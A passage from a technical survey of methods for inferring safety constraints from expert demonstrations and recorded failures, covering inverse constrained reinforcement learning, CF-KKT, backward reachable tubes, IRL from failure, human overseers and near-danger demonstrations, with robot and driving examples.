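Kim and colleagues guarantee that the learner behaves well, but not that it recovers the true constraint. With one task, given enough rounds, the algorithm finds a constraint under which the learner gets at least as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. With enough tasks, similar bounds hold on average for new tasks from the same source. The guarantees assume that the true constraint belongs to the family the algorithm searches, and they do not account for errors from having a limited number of demonstrations.

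Recovering the constraint exactly would take as many different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, all of whom give up reward because of the constraint. A grid of 100 cells with four actions would require 400 experts. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a "red herring" in realistic problems, because the learner only needs to be right about places it has a reason to visit.

In the main experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach ten different goals in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. With demonstrations of only one task, the algorithm inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them didn't work either. With demonstrations of all ten tasks together, the algorithm approximately recovered the maze.

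### Doing without the task reward

The methods so far need to know what each expert was trying to do. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, drop this assumption. They assume instead that each constraint is a limit on a weighted sum of feature counts, with unknown weights. If two policies both respect such a limit, so does any mixture of them, because the mixture's feature counts are an average of theirs. With $k$ safe demonstrators $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, the method therefore accepts every policy $\pi$ for which

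$$\mu(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\mu(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i = 1.$$

For example, one driver might spend 2 minutes of a trip close to pedestrians and 10 minutes above 50 km/h, while another spends 6 minutes close to pedestrians and 2 above 50 km/h. An agent that picks one of these styles at random averages 4 minutes close to pedestrians and 6 above 50 km/h, so the method accepts it. The method rejects an agent with 2 minutes of each, even though most of us would consider that agent safer than both drivers, because it has no information that less of each feature is better.

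Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the set is safe if the demonstrators are, even if the demonstrators are bad at their tasks, and that no larger set has this guarantee without further assumptions. Kim and colleagues object that the learner can only replay mixtures of what experts have already done, which may be far from optimal on a new task. Lindner and colleagues answer with a proof that this loss disappears with enough demonstrators, if the demonstrators are close to optimal and the new task comes from the same distribution as theirs. In a driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues' constraints led to safe driving and transferred to new tasks, while alternatives based on IRL often learned unsafe policies.

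The guarantee concerns expected totals, so it has the same weakness as Abbeel and Ng's bound when crashes are rare. When the learner estimates feature counts from recordings, the policy is safe only to within a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 requires, in the worst case, about 40 million recorded runs from each demonstrator, given 15 features, ten demonstrators, one constraint, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence.

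### CF-KKT: labelling imagined shortcuts as unsafe

The methods that learn from forgone reward have to find out what a more rewarding run would look like, and usually do so by trial and error in a simulator. ICSDICE, an offline method from 2024, uses a fixed dataset instead, but part of that dataset comes from policies that may break the constraint. In October 2026, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, proposed a method called Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT) that learns the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. It generates the more rewarding runs itself:

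1. Train a neural network on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and make 64 altered versions of the actions by adding random noise.
3. Run the original and altered actions through the network from the same starting state.
4. Score each run by its reward over the 24 steps, plus an estimate of the reward still to come after its last state.
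5. Keep the altered runs that score higher than the original, and train the constraint to mark them as unsafe.

The justification is a result they call Lemma 1. Let a run of $H$ steps pass through states $x_h$ with actions $u_h$, and give it the score

$$J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(x_h,u_h) + \gamma^H V^*(x_H).$$

Here $V^*(x_H)$ is the most reward obtainable from the last state without breaking the constraint, or $-\infty$ if breaking it is unavoidable. By the lemma, if the expert's trajectory is the best one that satisfies the constraint, and an altered run from the same state has a higher $J$, then the altered run breaks the constraint at some step.

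To prove it, suppose the altered run never breaks the constraint. If its last state has no safe continuation, its score is $-\infty$ and can't be higher than the expert's. Otherwise, following the altered run with the best safe continuation gives a safe trajectory with more reward than the expert's, which contradicts the assumption that the expert's was the best.

The term $V^*$ matters because a driver can gain a few seconds by accelerating towards a stationary lorry. It gives a run that ends in a doomed state a score of $-\infty$, so the run never counts as an improvement. In practice, CF-KKT estimates $V^*$ from the rewards that experts went on to earn, and experts are never in doomed states. The estimate may therefore be far too high there, and the method may label a run unsafe when it has only become doomed, though this error would help safety.

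Zhang and colleagues checked the labels against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Depending on the task, between 92% and 100% of the kept runs broke the constraint. The lemma implies only that each kept run has at least one bad step, but the training raises the average danger score of all 24 steps, so it can also raise the scores of harmless steps. In the HalfCheetah task, where the constraint is an invisible boundary, none of the kept runs were over the boundary at the first step and 83% were over it at the last.

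The second half of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for the best point under a constraint. If $c \le 0$ means that a state and action are allowed, and we leave out the terms for the dynamics, the conditions are

$$\nabla r = \lambda\nabla c, \qquad c \le 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda c = 0.$$

If the expert could still gain reward by moving in some direction, $\nabla r$ is not zero. Then $\lambda$ can't be zero either, so $c$ must be zero, which means the expert is at the edge of what the constraint allows. CF-KKT trains the constraint to satisfy an approximate version of these conditions at every recorded step.

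The method needs both the imagined runs and the KKT conditions. With only the imagined runs, the learned constraint ranked states well by danger but rejected every transition in a test set. With only the KKT conditions, it was too permissive in four of the five robot tasks. Using both came closest to accepting the right share of transitions.

The first comparison with other methods used four two-dimensional mazes with hidden obstacles. Zhang and colleagues scored each method by dividing the area marked unsafe on both the learned and true maps by the area marked unsafe on at least one of them, so a perfect map scores 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, ICSDICE averaged 0.425, and SMODICE, an imitation method they adapted to produce a map, averaged 0.379. For every method, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest danger scores as unsafe. The test therefore measures whether a method locates the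 danger correctly, but not whether it correctly estimates how much of the maze is dangerous.

A planner spent 4% to 9% of its time inside obstacles when it used CF-KKT's maps and 14% to 21% when it used ICSDICE's. Even with the true maps, it spent up to 6% of its time there because it cut corners. With CF-KKT's maps, the planner still reached the goal from most starting points, an average of 18.7 out of 20 in the Zigzag maze and 17.7 in the Wide maze, compared with 17.3 and 18.3 with ICSDICE's.

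The robot tasks gave these results, averaged over ten training runs:

| Task | What the hidden constraint limits | Violations per 1,000 steps, ICSDICE | Violations per 1,000 steps, CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant_ls | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| BlockedHopper | Angle of the foot joint | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| BlockedAnt | Speed of four joints | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| Walker_ls | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |
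| HalfCheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |

The reductions are large, but the results varied a lot between training runs. For Ant_ls, ICSDICE's standard deviation was 117, larger than its average. A robot that breaks its constraint on 54 steps out of 1,000 is also still unsafe.

CF-KKT learned the constraint in the robot tasks from about 50,000 recorded expert steps. ICSDICE and SMODICE used the same steps plus 200,000 from worse policies that could break the constraint. In the mazes, all the methods had about 30,000 safe steps, and the methods other than CF-KKT had 7,000 more that might include violations. But in the robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues then used CF-KKT's learned constraint to filter out the steps that looked unsafe from the 200,000, and trained the final policy on the rest as well as the expert steps. The robot results therefore show that safe data can be enough to learn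 a constraint, but not that the whole system can work without unsafe data. The maze results are clearer on this point, because the planner used only the learned map.

### When the premises are false

An expert who isn't optimal can mislead the learner in two ways. If the driver avoided the lot out of habit or didn't notice the entrance, the learner will infer a constraint that doesn't exist, which usually makes the agent too cautious. A careless expert causes the learner to miss a real constraint. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can't learn a constraint that even one demonstration breaks, so if a single driver clips the edge of the wet concrete, the algorithm can't learn that this part of the lot is off limits.

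Zhang and colleagues tested the first kind of error on a small scale. In a simpler version of their problem, they specified that the constraint was a boundary, so the learner only had to infer its position from one demonstration. The true position was −3 in both HalfCheetah and BlockedAnt. The learner's estimate was −2.98 for HalfCheetah but −2.05 for BlockedAnt, which would forbid nearly a unit of safe ground. They link the BlockedAnt error to the demonstration, which satisfied the optimality conditions less well.

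Kim and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require an optimal expert. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, their algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the learned policy earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe. Matching the expert's safety is a good result if the expert is safe enough.

The assumption of a known reward is harder to defend for driving. Anwar and colleagues argue that most tasks have the form "do this without doing that", and that the first part is often easy to write down. This is true for a robot that has to run forwards, but Knox and colleagues found serious errors in nearly all the driving rewards they examined. An error in the reward can lead the learner to infer a false constraint. If the reward leaves out comfort and the lot is merely bumpy, the learner will treat bumps as something it must always avoid.

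Zhang and colleagues tested CF-KKT with a neural network's estimate of the reward in place of the true one. When the network was trained to predict only the reward's size, violations per 1,000 steps rose from 54.3 to 133.5 on HalfCheetah and from 15.3 to 89.4 on BlockedAnt, both worse than ICSDICE with the true reward. Training the network to match the reward's slope as well lowered the rates to 51.1 and 67.0. But this training requires knowing the true reward's slope, so it doesn't work for tasks where nobody can write the reward down.

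The third premise, that the forbidden behaviour would have earned more reward, fails for many real dangers. Drivers lose time when they stop for a pedestrian, so a record of them stopping is good evidence of a constraint. But they would gain nothing by driving onto a frozen lake beside the road, so a record of them staying off it provides no evidence about the ice. This missing evidence does little harm as long as the task stays the same, because the agent has no reason to drive on the lake either.

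Problems arise when the task or the road changes. Suppose the back lane to the shop crosses a bridge that has collapsed. The ten drivers on the main road provide almost no evidence of the collapse. If roadworks then close the main road, the agent will choose the back lane because it has learned to avoid the lot. Demonstrations of other tasks would help only if the bridge had been on some other driver's best route.

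One response is to distrust anything unfamiliar, but it is hard to decide how much to distrust it. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, criticise methods like Anwar and colleagues' for judging whole trajectories. These methods multiply the network's outputs for all the steps, so 100 steps that each look 99% safe give a trajectory that looks only 37% safe. This may make an agent far too cautious.

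The agent can also become reckless, because the maximum-entropy model weights a trajectory by $e^{\text{reward}}$ times its estimated safety. If a step looks only 50% safe, the weight halves, but an extra 0.7 points of reward doubles it again. The agent can therefore prefer a high-reward step even when the estimated chance that it is unsafe is 50%.

Papadopoulos and Vouros's algorithm, SafeQIL, evaluates each step separately. The agent receives the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations, and a penalty or nothing in other states. The algorithm is also meant to keep the long-run value of an action in an unfamiliar state below the value of the expert's action in the most similar demonstrated state. An agent that has left familiar states can then do best by returning to them, instead of treating the whole trajectory as a failure.

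The SafeQIL paper proves that this ordering of values holds when each state is either familiar or not. In practice, familiarity is a matter of probability, so the ordering isn't guaranteed and the algorithm enforces it only approximately. SafeQIL also learns partly by acting in the environment, so it needs a simulator or somewhere safe to practise. Like CLARE, it can't distinguish unfamiliar states that are dangerous from those that are harmless.

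### Failures or doomed states?

Even if all the premises hold, the learned constraint may not be the one the expert had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that ICRL tends to recover the unsafe states together with every state from which failure is inevitable. Control engineers call this set a backward reachable tube.

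In the lorry example, the car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a driver who never hits the lorry never gets closer than that at full speed. The driver could be following either of two constraints: "don't hit the lorry" or "don't get into a state where hitting the lorry is inevitable". Any policy that obeys the first must also obey the second, or it would eventually hit the lorry. Any policy that obeys the second also obeys the first, because hitting the lorry is one of the states the second constraint rules out. The two constraints therefore have the same best policies, and we can't tell from safe demonstrations, however many we have, which one the driver was following.

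Qadri and colleagues then show which of the two a learner will find. They consider an unconstrained learner that is random enough to visit every state, and train a classifier to distinguish its states from the expert's. The ideal classifier gives each state the score

$$\hat{c}(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state. In unsafe and doomed states the expert's frequency is zero, so the score is infinite. If the expert visits every other state at least occasionally, the score is finite everywhere else, and the states with infinite scores are exactly the backward reachable tube.

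A dataset without crashes contains no doomed states, so a learner that only labels recorded states can't discover them. A learner can instead compare the expert with a freer policy and look for states that the freer policy reaches but the expert never does. However, this requires the expert to visit every safe state, which is unrealistic when some situations are rare. A harmless state that occurs on one trip in 100,000 will probably be missing from 10,000 trips, and the learner then can't distinguish it from a doomed one. Demonstrations of several tasks improve the coverage but don't solve this problem.

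The disadvantage is that doomed states depend on the vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a heavy truck that brakes half as hard as the car needs 50 metres to stop. A constraint learned from truck drivers would forbid the car from driving at that speed within 50 metres of the lorry, even though the car can stop in 25 metres.

Conversely, a constraint learned from car drivers allows that speed at 30 metres, where the truck can no longer avoid a crash. If the truck plans ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes, it will still slow down in time, because it predicts that it would otherwise enter a forbidden state, but if it only checks whether its current state is allowed, it will crash.

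Qadri and colleagues tested the theory with Kim and colleagues' algorithm on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle. They used about 200 combinations of start and goal, and two versions of the car, one able to turn and change speed about twice as fast as the other. The learned constraints resembled the backward reachable tubes that they calculated separately, and the less agile car had a larger forbidden region. They attributed the remaining errors to parts of the space that the expert rarely visited.

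According to Qadri and colleagues, earlier researchers may have missed the effect because they commonly tested ICRL on agile robots. A robot that can stop or turn almost instantly has hardly any doomed states, so its learned constraint looks just like the obstacle.

They suggest recovering the obstacle itself by learning a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics, then forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. A state 40 metres from the lorry at full speed would no longer be forbidden, because the car could still avoid a collision from there, even though the truck could not. They leave this for future work. For a vehicle fleet, it would require demonstrations from vehicles with different brakes, or from the same vehicles on dry and icy roads.

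## The view that a few real failures should serve as negative examples

Safe demonstrations contain little information about dangers that nobody had a reason to approach, such as the collapsed bridge on the back lane. Under the same maximum-entropy model, about 190 drivers in a row would have to avoid the lane before their record became 1,000 times as likely with a ban on the lane as without one. Even then, we wouldn't know what was wrong with the lane or where, while a single recording of a car driving into the gap would show both.

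A recording of a real failure can serve as a negative example, which shows behaviour the agent should avoid. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) argue in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* that negative examples are often easy to get. People learn to drive by trial and error, so there are failed attempts as well as good ones, and labelling a run as a success or a failure is simple even when nobody can write down the reward. Factories could use records of products that missed their quality specifications. Yet according to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most work on imitation learning treats failed demonstrations only as data to exclude.

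A labelled failure helps directly with two of the three gaps. It identifies a dangerous situation, and it gives the learner something to contrast with the expert's behaviour without having to cause accidents itself. It helps less with severity, because a scratched bumper and a death both get the label "failed".

### Inverse reinforcement learning from failure

Shiarlis and colleagues extend maximum-entropy IRL to look for a policy whose feature counts match those of the successes and differ from those of the failures. Let $\hat\mu_k^E$ and $\hat\mu_k^F$ be the average counts of feature $k$ in the successful and failed runs. Let $\mu_k(\pi|E)$ and $\mu_k(\pi|F)$ be the policy's own counts when it starts from the same states as the successes and the failures. The problem is then

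$$\max_{\pi,\theta,z}\; H(\pi) + \sum_k \theta_k z_k - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mu_k(\pi|E) = \hat\mu_k^E, \qquad \mu_k(\pi|F) - \hat\mu_k^F = z_k.$$

$H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy. Each $z_k$ is the difference between the policy and the failures on one feature, $\theta_k$ is the importance of that difference, and $\lambda$ limits how large the $\theta_k$ can get. The solution is a reward in which each feature has two weights added together, $w_k^E$ from the successes and $w_k^F$ from the failures. The algorithm finds them as follows:

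1. Compute the average feature counts of the successes and the failures, and set every $w_k^F$ to zero.
2. Find the maximum-entropy policy for the current reward and compute its feature counts.
3. Update each $w_k^E$ by a small step, as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, with the successes as the expert's demonstrations.
4. Set each $w_k^F$ to $(\mu_k(\pi|F) - \hat\mu_k^F)/\lambda$.
5. Reduce $\lambda$ by a fixed factor until it reaches a chosen minimum, and go back to step 2. Stop when the weights settle.

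Because $\lambda$ starts large, the failures have almost no effect at first. Osa and colleagues describe this as finding good weights for the successes before turning to the failures. Without the gradual start, a small change in $w^E$ can cause a large change in $w^F$, and the policy can oscillate.

Step 4 shows how failures help with collisions. In plain maximum-entropy IRL, the gradient on the collision weight shrinks to zero as the learner stops colliding, and in the two-option example the weight took about 22,000 updates to reach −10. If every failed run contains a collision, the learner collides in 1% of its runs, and $\lambda$ has fallen to 0.1, then the failures contribute $(0.01 - 1)/0.1 = -9.9$ to the weight in a single step. This contribution remains even when the learner stops colliding.

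The size of the penalty still isn't evidence of severity, because it depends on $\lambda$, which the designer chooses. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the same recordings would contribute −99.

Failed runs usually have a lot in common with successful ones. Suppose every successful run reaches its destination without a collision. Every failed run contains a collision, but 90% still reach the destination. With $\lambda = 0.1$, once the learner matches the successes, the failures contribute −10 to the collision weight and only +1 to the arrival weight. If all the failed runs had arrived, they would contribute nothing to the arrival weight. The learner can therefore avoid collisions without also avoiding the destination.

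However, if the successes and failures begin from the same states, the objective's first condition already fixes all of the policy's feature counts, so the failures can't change the solution. They can still help the algorithm approach it sooner, which is useful for collisions, where the plain method is so slow. Failures can change the solution if they start in situations that the successes don't cover, or if the designer describes them with extra features, which the method allows.

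### What the experiments on IRL from failure found

In the first test, a simulated robot had to reach a target on a grid that also contained a moving obstacle. Shiarlis and colleagues wrote one reward to generate the good demonstrations and another to generate the bad ones:

| Scenario | Good demonstrator | Bad demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reaches the target and avoids the obstacle | Hits the obstacle |
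| Overlapping | Reaches the target and avoids the obstacle | Hits the obstacle and reaches the target |
| Complementary | Reaches the target and ignores the obstacle | Hits the obstacle |

In all three scenarios, the method earned more of the good demonstrator's reward than plain IRL did. In the complementary scenario, it also hit the obstacle less than plain IRL, and even less than the good demonstrator. In the contrasting scenario, the two methods avoided the obstacle about equally well, since the successes already showed how. But the reward learned with failures was low around the obstacle, while plain IRL's reward was flat there.

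In this small world, bad demonstrations from only five starting states still helped when the number of starting states for the good demonstrations rose from 5 to 2,000. The results were similar in a simulated factory with 512 states.

The last test used 47 recordings of an expert steering a real telepresence robot towards one person while avoiding another. For safety reasons, the 59 failures came from a simulator, where someone deliberately made the robot drive into people, follow them or stand too close. There was no true reward to test against, so Shiarlis and colleagues learned one reward from each set of recordings and used those instead. The method beat plain IRL on the reward learned from the expert but did no better at avoiding the one learned from the failures. They did not run the learned policy on the robot.

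*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out that the method also requires someone to label the failures and that its reward has to be a weighted sum of known features. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already replaced the weighted sum with neural networks. Xie, Li and colleagues (2019) developed a Bayesian version in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

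### Which step was the mistake?

Suppose a driver travelling at 20 metres per second notices the stationary lorry when it is 20 metres away, brakes fully and hits it. The mistake was still travelling at that speed 25 metres from the lorry, and braking afterwards was correct. A learner that avoids every action in the recording will learn not to brake. Blaming only the last few actions makes this worse, because they are all braking.

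*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* criticises methods that penalise every step of a failed run equally, because this discards the parts the demonstrator got right. Its own method penalises only the points where the run diverges from learned patterns of behaviour. According to *CARF* (2026), part of a failed run can closely resemble a successful one and still contain the critical error, so similarity to a success does not reliably show that a part was correct.

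Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TW-CRL*, use timing instead. They define a trap state as one from which the agent can never reach its goal, which is close to a doomed state. The later a state comes in a failed run, the more likely it is to be a trap. For a run of $T$ steps, they give step $t$ the weight

$$w(t) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}\right)^t,$$

where $\alpha$ is a number the designer chooses. A neural network then learns a reward close to $+w(t)$ for the states in successful runs and $-w(t)$ for those in failed runs. With $T = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight is 0.01 at step 25, 0.29 at step 50, 0.67 at step 60 and almost 1 from step 80 onwards.

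The method suits the lorry example because the crash is already unavoidable in the last states, and it assigns blame to those states instead of the braking. It suits slow disasters less well. If a truck with failing brakes starts down a long mountain road and crashes at the bottom, the crash may be unavoidable from the start, but the method assigns almost no blame to the first quarter of the descent.

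Li and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, using 5 to 35 successful demonstrations in the tasks for which they report the number. In the harder of two mazes with hidden traps, the method earned an average return of 201, compared with 114 for the best alternative. In the easier maze, it earned 253, compared with 196. Training on successes alone or failures alone was slower and led to slightly lower final performance. Time weighting also worked better than assigning a constant +1 or −1 to every state, especially in the harder maze.

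However, the method begins with only successes. The failures come from the agent's own attempts during training, so these results don't show what a company could learn from an existing log of accidents. Li and colleagues also report the returns without saying how often the trained agents fell into traps.

### OSIL: comparing bad runs with mixed ones

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses data closer to a company's log. The data consist of a small set of runs that someone has marked as undesirable, such as drives through red lights, and a large set of unmarked runs that may be safe or unsafe. The runs in both sets complete the task well. Nobody has labelled individual steps or supplied a reward, and the agent can't try actions in the environment.

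OSIL learns a cost $c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for each step. If $C(\tau)$ is the discounted total cost of a run, the model gives the probability that an undesirable run $\tau_N$ is worse than an unmarked run $\tau_U$ as

$$P(\tau_N \text{ is worse}) = \frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)} + e^{C(\tau_U)}}.$$

Training maximizes this probability over many pairs. A step that is equally common in both sets adds the same amount to both totals on average, so giving it a high cost doesn't help tell the sets apart. The cost should therefore concentrate on steps typical of the undesirable runs. The agent then imitates the unmarked runs but is penalized for actions with a high expected long-run cost.

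Across six simulated tasks, OSIL was about as safe as a method that had the true rewards and costs, and Burnwal and colleagues report that it outperformed the best alternative by nearly 2.8 times. When they reduced the number of undesirable runs in the dataset for one navigation task from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, the results gradually worsened, but OSIL stayed ahead of the alternatives each time. They attribute the decline to poorer coverage of the undesirable behaviour.

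Five bad runs can be useful, but these broke the limits by a large margin, in benchmarks where unsafe behaviour is common. The comparison also gets harder as failures get shorter. OSIL trains on short pieces of each run, and if a two-hour drive contains one bad second, nearly all of its pieces look like ordinary driving.

### Learning from failures without copying them

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, avoid part of the credit problem by training the policy to copy actions only from successful runs. Their agent also learns a value for each state and action, which estimates the long-run reward from there, using a fixed dataset of both successes and collisions. Among the actions it copies, the policy gives more weight to those with high values compared with other actions in the same state.

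The collisions still affect the policy indirectly. Suppose one successful run squeezed past a table leg and another went around the table. If other runs hit the leg, the value of passing close to it falls, and the policy gives less weight to copying the run that squeezed past.

Wang and colleagues trained on 200,000 recorded steps from a simulated room, nine from successful runs for every one from a run that ended in a collision. They then tested the policies in three simulated rooms:

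| Training method | Collisions, all rooms | Collisions, hardest room | Reached the goal, all rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy successes, no values | 13.1% | 30.7% | 82.2% |
| Values and policy from successes | 12.3% | 27.4% | 83.3% |
| Values and policy from all runs | 14.8% | 32.4% | 80.8% |
| Values from all runs, policy from successes | 10.9% | 25.3% | 85.3% |

Simply adding the failures to the training data made the robot collide more often than training on successes alone. Using the failures only to learn values reduced collisions, but the improvement over successes alone was 1.4 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of either result. In tests on two real robots trained only in simulation, this method completed routes on which the others collided or got stuck.

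Wang and colleagues wrote the reward by hand, including the collision penalty, so this is not IRL. It is evidence about how to use failures once someone has decided how bad they are. *Failing Forward* (2026) uses failures more directly, in robot controllers that take images and written instructions. One part of the system learns from failed runs, and its output helps steer the robot away from similar actions.

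### Overseers who block dangerous actions

Some negative examples don't require an accident. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent learn to play Atari video games and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. A second program learned to imitate the person's decisions so that it could take over the blocking. Each blocked action is a negative example that shows exactly which step was the mistake.

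After four hours of human oversight, the system prevented every catastrophe in the games where catastrophes were simple to recognise, without affecting the agent's learning. An ordinary agent that had to learn from its own catastrophes kept causing them because it forgot how to avoid them. But Saunders and colleagues concluded that the method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments. In a shorter version of the paper, they call constant oversight "prohibitively expensive for current algorithms".

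An overseer must watch a careful agent for far longer than a reckless one to collect the same number of dangerous actions. Suppose the blocking program needs 1,000 examples. If the agent attempts a dangerous action every ten seconds, the overseer can collect them in under three hours. If it attempts one an hour, collecting them takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

Self-driving car companies already pay for some of this labour, because test cars often have a safety driver. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), one existing method treats the moment a person takes over from a robot as a negative reward. This works even if the person's correction is poor, as long as the decision to intervene was good. But it makes the reward depend on the overseer's judgement. A nervous overseer will mark harmless situations as dangerous, and a slow one will take over after the real mistake.

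### Demonstrating states just short of danger

A person can also show the learner which states can lead to danger. *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function* (Yang, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) defines potentially dangerous states as those that an agent must pass through before it reaches a dangerous one. An agent that avoids all potentially dangerous states therefore can't reach a dangerous one, so nobody has to demonstrate a crash.

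A barrier function $h(s)$ is trained to be positive in states from the expert's demonstrations and negative in potentially dangerous ones. The policy then learns to earn the inferred reward without letting $h$ fall too quickly. In a simulated race car task, the collision rate fell from 0.58 to 0.49 with 8 moving obstacles and from 1.00 to 0.80 with 16. For a drone among 32 obstacles, it fell from 0.61 to 0.31, though the results varied widely between runs.

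In these experiments, a program supplied the dangerous examples, and no person demonstrated them. The examples were 1,024 states in which the agent was closer to an obstacle than a fixed distance, so they amount to a hand-written safety rule. The rule also doesn't account for speed. If the threshold were two metres, a state 20 metres from the lorry would not count as potentially dangerous, even if the car were going too fast to stop in time.

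In a follow-up study, *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 12 people to teach a robot arm to serve coffee. The researchers paused the robot at several points, and participants moved their own arms around it to show which distances felt safe or unsafe. Participants also tilted the cup to show which angles would risk a spill. Each session took less than an hour and produced about 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-danger states. Participants later worked beside the robot and rated it highly for safety.

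In another test, the robot cut food with a knife while a person's arm was nearby. The researchers used their own arms to supply 450 near-danger states. The robot never touched the arm in ten runs and finished the task in nine, whereas two methods that did not use these states led to contact in all ten.

Part of the improvement comes from how the 2024 system uses $h$. Before carrying out an action, the system checks it with a model of the robot and picks another if $h$ would fall too quickly. In an early test with simulated cars, training the policy and $h$ together led to danger in 77.7% of runs, while learning $h$ first and then checking actions reduced this to 3.3%.

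The method needs a fair number of near-danger examples. It worked with as few as one for every two safe states in the simulated car task, and one for every four in a task where a robot arm pushed a block. With fewer, the barrier became too permissive. Some of these examples can be collected safely, as when a person slowly moves an arm towards a paused robot. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them may not be feasible for driving, where demonstrating near-danger states could endanger people.

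### Failure-aware IRL for language models

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) uses "failure" to mean a pair of texts that the learned reward ranks in the wrong order or scores almost equally, rather than a dangerous event.

The researchers trained small language models to produce less toxic text, then tried to infer the reward behind that training. For each of 20,000 prompts, they paired the original model's answer with the retrained model's and treated the retrained model's as better. Their method learns one reward from all the pairs, with a correction that increases the required gap between the two scores when the reward currently ranks a pair wrongly or scores its answers too closely.

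When Patel and colleagues retrained a model with the inferred reward, about 6% of its answers were toxic, compared with 9% for ordinary IRL and 4% for the original reward. The evidence that the method recovers the true reward is mixed. They write that the version without toxicity labels had the lowest error on a measure of distance from the true reward, but in their table a version with labels had the lowest error, at 0.628. The better variant without labels had an error of 0.822, worse than the 0.709 for the comparable ordinary method.

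The stricter conditions also provably narrow the set of possible rewards. Almost any extra condition would do the same, and narrowing the set doesn't guarantee that the true reward stays in it. A more basic limitation for rare accidents is that the method concentrates on difficult examples already in the data, so it can't supply a kind of danger that none of those examples contain.

### Failures of a kind nobody has recorded

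The main objection to relying on a few real failures is that they cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened. If there were 100 equally likely kinds of failure, five recorded failures would cover at most five of them, and 50 would cover about 40 on average.

The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly the share of failures in the log that are the only one of their kind. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. If 20 of 50 recorded crashes are one-offs, the next crash has about a 40% chance of being of a new kind. This estimate assumes that the agent fails in the same ways as the drivers in the log, which it may not.

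One reply is that the learner can generalize from a failure to other situations. If the features include the distance to other road users, a collision with a cyclist on one street can lower the reward for passing close to cyclists on every street. Five starting states were enough for Shiarlis and colleagues because their features described the robot's position relative to the obstacle. But a learner learns nothing useful about ice from a collision on black ice if none of its features measure the road surface.

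Another reply is that the log keeps growing, and the agent can learn from each new kind of failure after it has happened only a few times. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that bumps into shelves, but it is much harder to accept if each failure kills a pedestrian.

Overseers and near-danger demonstrations reduce the need to wait for accidents, because people can choose which dangers to cover. They work for dangers that people can recognise in advance and approach safely. People can anticipate a child running into the road but can't safely approach that danger in a demonstration, so the negative examples would have to come from a simulator or a written description.

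## The view that failures should be simulated or described

Most drivers have never hit a pedestrian, but all would recognise such a collision in a film, and most could describe one in a sentence. People can provide this knowledge, which driving logs lack, without anyone getting hurt. Some researchers therefore ask people to judge invented dangers or describe real ones, and use a model of the environment to generate situations missing from the data.

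Unlike CF-KKT's imagined runs, these methods can also cover dangers that nobody would gain by approaching, such as thin ice.

### ReQueST: asking a person about invented behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed an early version of this idea called ReQueST. It works as follows:

1. Let an agent move at random in the training environment. Use the recordings to train a model that can generate starting states and predict what follows each action.
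2. Use the model to invent runs that nobody has carried out.
3. Ask a person to label each step of these runs as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train several neural networks to predict the labels, and convert their predictions into a reward with a fixed number of points for each label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied with what the reward treats as good and bad. Then let an agent plan its actions to maximise it.

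Random invented runs would waste most of the person's time, so ReQueST searches for the run $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau).$$

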